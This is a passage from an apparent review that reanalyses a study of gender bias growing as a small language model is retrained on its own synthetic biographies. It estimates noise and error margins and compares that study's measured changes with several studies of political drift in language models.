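Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied how gender bias changes when a model trains repeatedly on synthetic text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of human biographies or by using three complete biographies as examples. Some models continued training from the previous round's weights, while others restarted from the same earlier weights each round. They also trained a comparison series on human biographies only.

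In the bias test, each model had to choose the right profession for a biography from two options. The gap in the table is the squared difference between the shares of men's and women's biographies that the model classified correctly, calculated for each profession and then averaged.

| Round | Continued weights, continued biographies | Continued weights, new biographies | Restarted weights, continued biographies | Restarted weights, new biographies |
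|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |
| Average change per round | +1.24 | +0.05 | +0.95 | +1.14 |

These results have no error bars, and the changes between rounds vary much more than the averages suggest. In the first series, the gap rose by 6.20 in total, and 4.47 of that came in round 4. In the second, it rose for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting value.

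The restarted models give a rough estimate of the noise, because all five models in a series began from the same weights. Within each series, their gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.6. This may overstate the noise, since each round used different synthetic data and some of the variation could be a real trend. With so few models, the 95% margin for a difference between two of them is about 5. The total rise clearly exceeds that margin in the first series, just reaches it in the fourth, and falls short in the other two. The changes from one round to the next are all smaller than the margin, so few of them mean much on their own.

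All 20 later models had a larger gap than the starting model, by an average of 3.8. This is better evidence than any single round, but the 20 results aren't independent, because every comparison uses the same starting value. If the starting model happened to have an unusually small gap, all 20 later models would seem more biased. The average difference is about 2.4 times the estimated noise in that one value. Retraining the starting model with several seeds would take little compute and would help check whether its gap was unusually small. In the two series with continued weights, a steady rise could also come from a random walk.

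In the second series, the later decline in the gap may reflect lost ability rather than reduced bias, because a model that guesses everyone's profession at random treats men and women equally. Proskurina and colleagues found that by round 5 the model's accuracy at choosing professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and its accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions from 42% to 25%, the level of random guessing. Noise has the opposite effect on the gap. Random errors in the 28 differences don't cancel after squaring, so they make the average gap larger even when the model is equally accurate for men and women.

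Other measures moved in different directions. In the first series, SoFA, a separate measure of social bias, rose every round, from 0.51 to 1.02. But on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs, the model's preference for the stereotypical sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. Proskurina and colleagues describe a consistent increase in bias before general performance declines, but MMLU scores were already falling in the early rounds of most series. Their results make some increase in bias likely but don't establish its size per round.

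### The measured changes side by side

The studies use different scales, so the sizes of the changes they report are not directly comparable. Some of the noise estimates were calculated above from the published results.

| Study | Design | Measured change | Noise estimate | Errors not measured or ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning | 50 questions per topic, five answers each | Neutrality on immigration up 0.38 after WildChat | 95% margin of at most 0.20 from questions and sampling | Training seeds; grading errors that differ between checkpoints |
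| Bhatia and colleagues, preference optimisation | The same questions, three methods | 0.00 to 0.27 after UltraFeedback | The same margin of at most 0.20; about 0.07 in the worked example | Training seeds; a more direct way of answering |
| Liu and colleagues, opinion mixtures | 11 mixtures, five training paths, three models | Agreement from 0.00 to 0.99 in Llama after fine-tuning | Standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 across three seeds | Choice of training examples; seeds for education and religion |
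| Liu and colleagues, distillation | 135 pairs of students | Average gaps of 1.0 to 5.6 points | Standard error of 0.84 points per average, if seeds add 4 points of noise | The students' own seed noise |
| Weber and colleagues | 100 questionnaires per version | 1.19 and 1.34 units on 20-unit scales | Standard errors of 0.09 and 0.08 from repeated runs | Wording; language; less emphatic answers |
| *Turning right?* | More than 3,000 runs of 62 statements | Significant rightward tilt, still on the libertarian left | Variation between repeated runs | Choice of statements; cause of the change |
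| Aksoy and colleagues | Four dated GPT versions, several prompts, 4,000 answers | Newer versions less left-leaning | Statistical tests of drift between versions | Opinions outside the questionnaires; cause of the change |
| *Changing Tunes* | 200 questions every week for 36 weeks | Small rightward shift | Variation between weeks with the same version | Choice of questions; news; more hedging |
| *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* | Ratings of the same items on different days | Difference up 0.06 to 0.14 points from day 1 to day 25 for most models | Difference after one day | Direction of the change; effect of the elections |
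| Proskurina and colleagues | Five rounds of training in four settings | Gap up 0.05 to 1.24 per round on average | Standard deviation of about 1.6 between restarted models | Training seeds; chance error in the shared starting model |
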